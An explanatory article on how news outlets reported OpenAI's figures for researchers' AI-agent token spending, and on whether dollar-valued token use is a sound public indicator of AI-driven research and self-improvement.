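Kahn found part of this circular. Pachocki's strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly was the need to build defences, which means using more powerful AI to counter the dangers of powerful AI. The two positions could be consistent if companies slowed down at the same time, since a company that stopped alone might be unable to defend against its rivals' models. But a simultaneous slowdown depends on international coordination, which Pachocki was still asking governments to make a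 priority.

The essay made the usage figures seem more alarming. The figures show that researchers use agents heavily, but they are weak evidence of self-improvement because they don't measure whether the agents' work makes the next model better.

The figures can't show whether OpenAI slowed down, either. Usage at the 90th percentile more than tripled between August and October, after Pachocki's essay. That doesn't contradict him, because he was writing about scaling up models. Researchers' token use could rise even if OpenAI trained new models more slowly, since they can use agents for safety work.

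### "Graded its own work"

Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an 'Automated Research Intern'* (2026) was among the most sceptical reports, pointing out that OpenAI set the goal, wrote the definition, took the measurements and published the result. It considered the metrics probably accurate but said that "a bigger token bill is not a discovery". Ainauten, a German AI news site, welcomed the numbers after a debate that had relied on anecdotes, but noted that they came from a company that sells agents.

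OpenAI has a commercial reason to make heavy use look normal, since a customer who used as many tokens as its researchers would be very profitable. Two days after the report, the company's chief financial officer published *The Work Now Within Reach* (Friar, 2026), a post promoting GPT-6 Astra to people and businesses.

Gear Live suggests watching how quickly OpenAI releases better models. That is closer to what matters than the spending figure, but release dates are also misleading, because a company can release models faster when it has more chips or hold one back for reasons unrelated to its research. ITPro has reported, for example, that OpenAI decided not to release one Astra model because of safety worries.

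### Common mistakes

Most of the errors in the coverage involve who used the tokens or what the dollars mean:

| Wording | Problem |
|---|---|
| "Active users" spend over $7,000 (dev.ua) | About nine in ten of the people ranked used less |
| The "average" researcher spent over $600 (dev.ua) | $600 was the median, and the average was at least $940 |
| Researchers "spend around $600" (ITPro) | Half used less than the median, and some used many times more |
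| "Computing costs" of $600 and $7,000 (Kahn) | These are list-price values, and OpenAI's own cost was probably much lower |
| The "typical researcher" ran four agents at once (Tunguz) | OpenAI used four as an example of heavy parallel use and didn't call it typical for August |

Describing $7,000 as the usage of the "top 10%" is accurate if it means everyone in that group used at least that much. dev.ua gets this right later in its article.

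The gap between the median and the heaviest users is also less unusual than it looks. Kahn suggests that a few people are comfortable running many agents while most use them hesitantly. Jellyfish, which makes software for managing engineering teams, found a similar pattern in a survey of 12,000 developers. According to 华尔街见闻's *月烧 1.5 万亿 token，年烧 1.32 亿美元*, the median was about 51 million tokens a month and the 90th percentile was about 380 million, a ratio of about 7.5. The ratio at OpenAI in August was about 12.

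### Is token spending a good public indicator?

OpenAI wants the law to require AI companies to report their progress towards recursive self-improvement. It argued that disclosing risks and incidents is "necessary, but not sufficient", because people also need to know how AI is driving research inside the companies that build it if they are to have a meaningful say in how it develops. In a post on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI safety, OpenAI said it hoped the data would inform a debate about how fast research should accelerate, and in which direction.

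*OpenAI, 자동화 연구 인턴 목표 달성 발표와 함께 공개한 사내 측정치* (2026), a post on the Korean developer forum PyTorchKR, notes that AI companies often say their research is speeding up but seldom publish daily token use per researcher. Once OpenAI did, outsiders such as Emberson could work out how fast usage was growing.

A legal requirement to report these figures would keep companies from stopping when the numbers became embarrassing, and it could make them measure the same things. Anthropic's measurements leave out spending per person, so nobody can compare it directly with OpenAI.

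Dollar spending is a better measure of computing power than a count of tokens. A token from a large model usually takes more computing power than one from a small model, and the price roughly reflects that. If researchers moved routine work to a small model, the token count might not change, but the dollar value would fall.

The disadvantage is that a price cut lowers the total even if agents do just as much work. Companies could avoid this by valuing every month's usage at the same prices, as statisticians do when they adjust economic output for inflation.

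Fixed prices wouldn't help with a model that has never been sold. The company would have to choose a price for it, and a low price would make its usage look small. This is a serious weakness in an indicator of self-improvement, because the public most needs information about powerful models that a company uses only internally.

A dispute in the autumn showed how much the method of pricing matters. Lauren Tan, an engineer at SpaceXAI, had used about 1.5 trillion tokens in 30 days, according to her public profile on Cursor, a coding tool. Another developer, Peter Piekarczyk, valued them at $8 per million, which came to about $11 million for the month. 华尔街见闻 shows how far that estimate could fall:

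| Assumption | Price per million tokens | Value for 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Piekarczyk's average price | $8 | about $11 million |
| Average from another user's Claude Opus 5.5 bill | $0.41 | about $615,000 |
| Every token cached, at the Opus 5.5 price | $0.20 | $300,000 |

The highest value is about 37 times the lowest. OpenAI can be much more precise because its logs record whether each token was cached input, fresh input or output. But it published only the dollar amounts, so outsiders can't repeat the calculation.

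People can also inflate their usage. In The Star's *More more more tech workers max out their AI use* (2026), two people familiar with the companies' practices said that staff at OpenAI and Meta competed on internal token leaderboards. The American Bazaar cites a Business Insider report of a culture of token spending at OpenAI. According to Axios, Altman joked in June that it was an "embarrassment" that the world's heaviest token user worked elsewhere.

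Peter Steinberger, the OpenAI engineer whose team used $1.3 million of tokens in one month of the spring, estimated in October that his latest monthly total was about $10 million. 华尔街见闻 reports that when the audience at a conference gasped, he added that not all of it had been useful.

A company may want usage that produces little finished work. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* quotes a Meta engineer who suspected that Meta's leaderboard was meant to generate records of real work for training its next coding model. This is one employee's guess, and there is no evidence that OpenAI had the same motive. If a company did use its staff's sessions this way, its token total would partly measure how much training data it collected.

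An outside audit would solve only some of these problems. An auditor could check the token total against server logs and confirm which prices the company used. Judging whether the agents' work had advanced the research would be much harder, because the auditor would need access to experiments that companies want to keep secret. OpenAI said it would balance transparency against the need to protect proprietary information.

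Token spending is a useful early sign that researchers are relying more on agents, especially when it rises as sharply as it did in August, but it is a poor measure of how much AI research the agents are doing. A reporting rule that included token spending should also require token counts by model and success rates on a fixed set of tasks.

### How did coverage of the November report compare?

In November, reporters paid more attention to what the agents had achieved. Udinmwen's TechRadar headline contrasted the agents' 79% success rate at checking training runs with their trouble in core software engineering. EconoTimes and The Rundown AI also put success rates in their headlines. None of the three led with the new top figure of about $23,000 a day, which was more than three times September's.

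OpenAI's presentation probably helped shape how the press and commentators read the figure. Its September report began its findings with the dollar figures, while the title of its November report included "jagged frontier", a reference to the agents' uneven performance. OpenAI also listed agent usage under "Inputs" and code, experiments and its capability index under "Outputs", which makes it harder to mistake a large token total for a research result.

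The confusion over cost remained. An alternative title for Udinmwen's article describes top researchers as running up $23,000 a day in "compute bills", but the figure is still a valuation at list prices. Large token totals were also less surprising by then. A few weeks earlier, developers had argued over whether one engineer's usage was worth $132 million a year.
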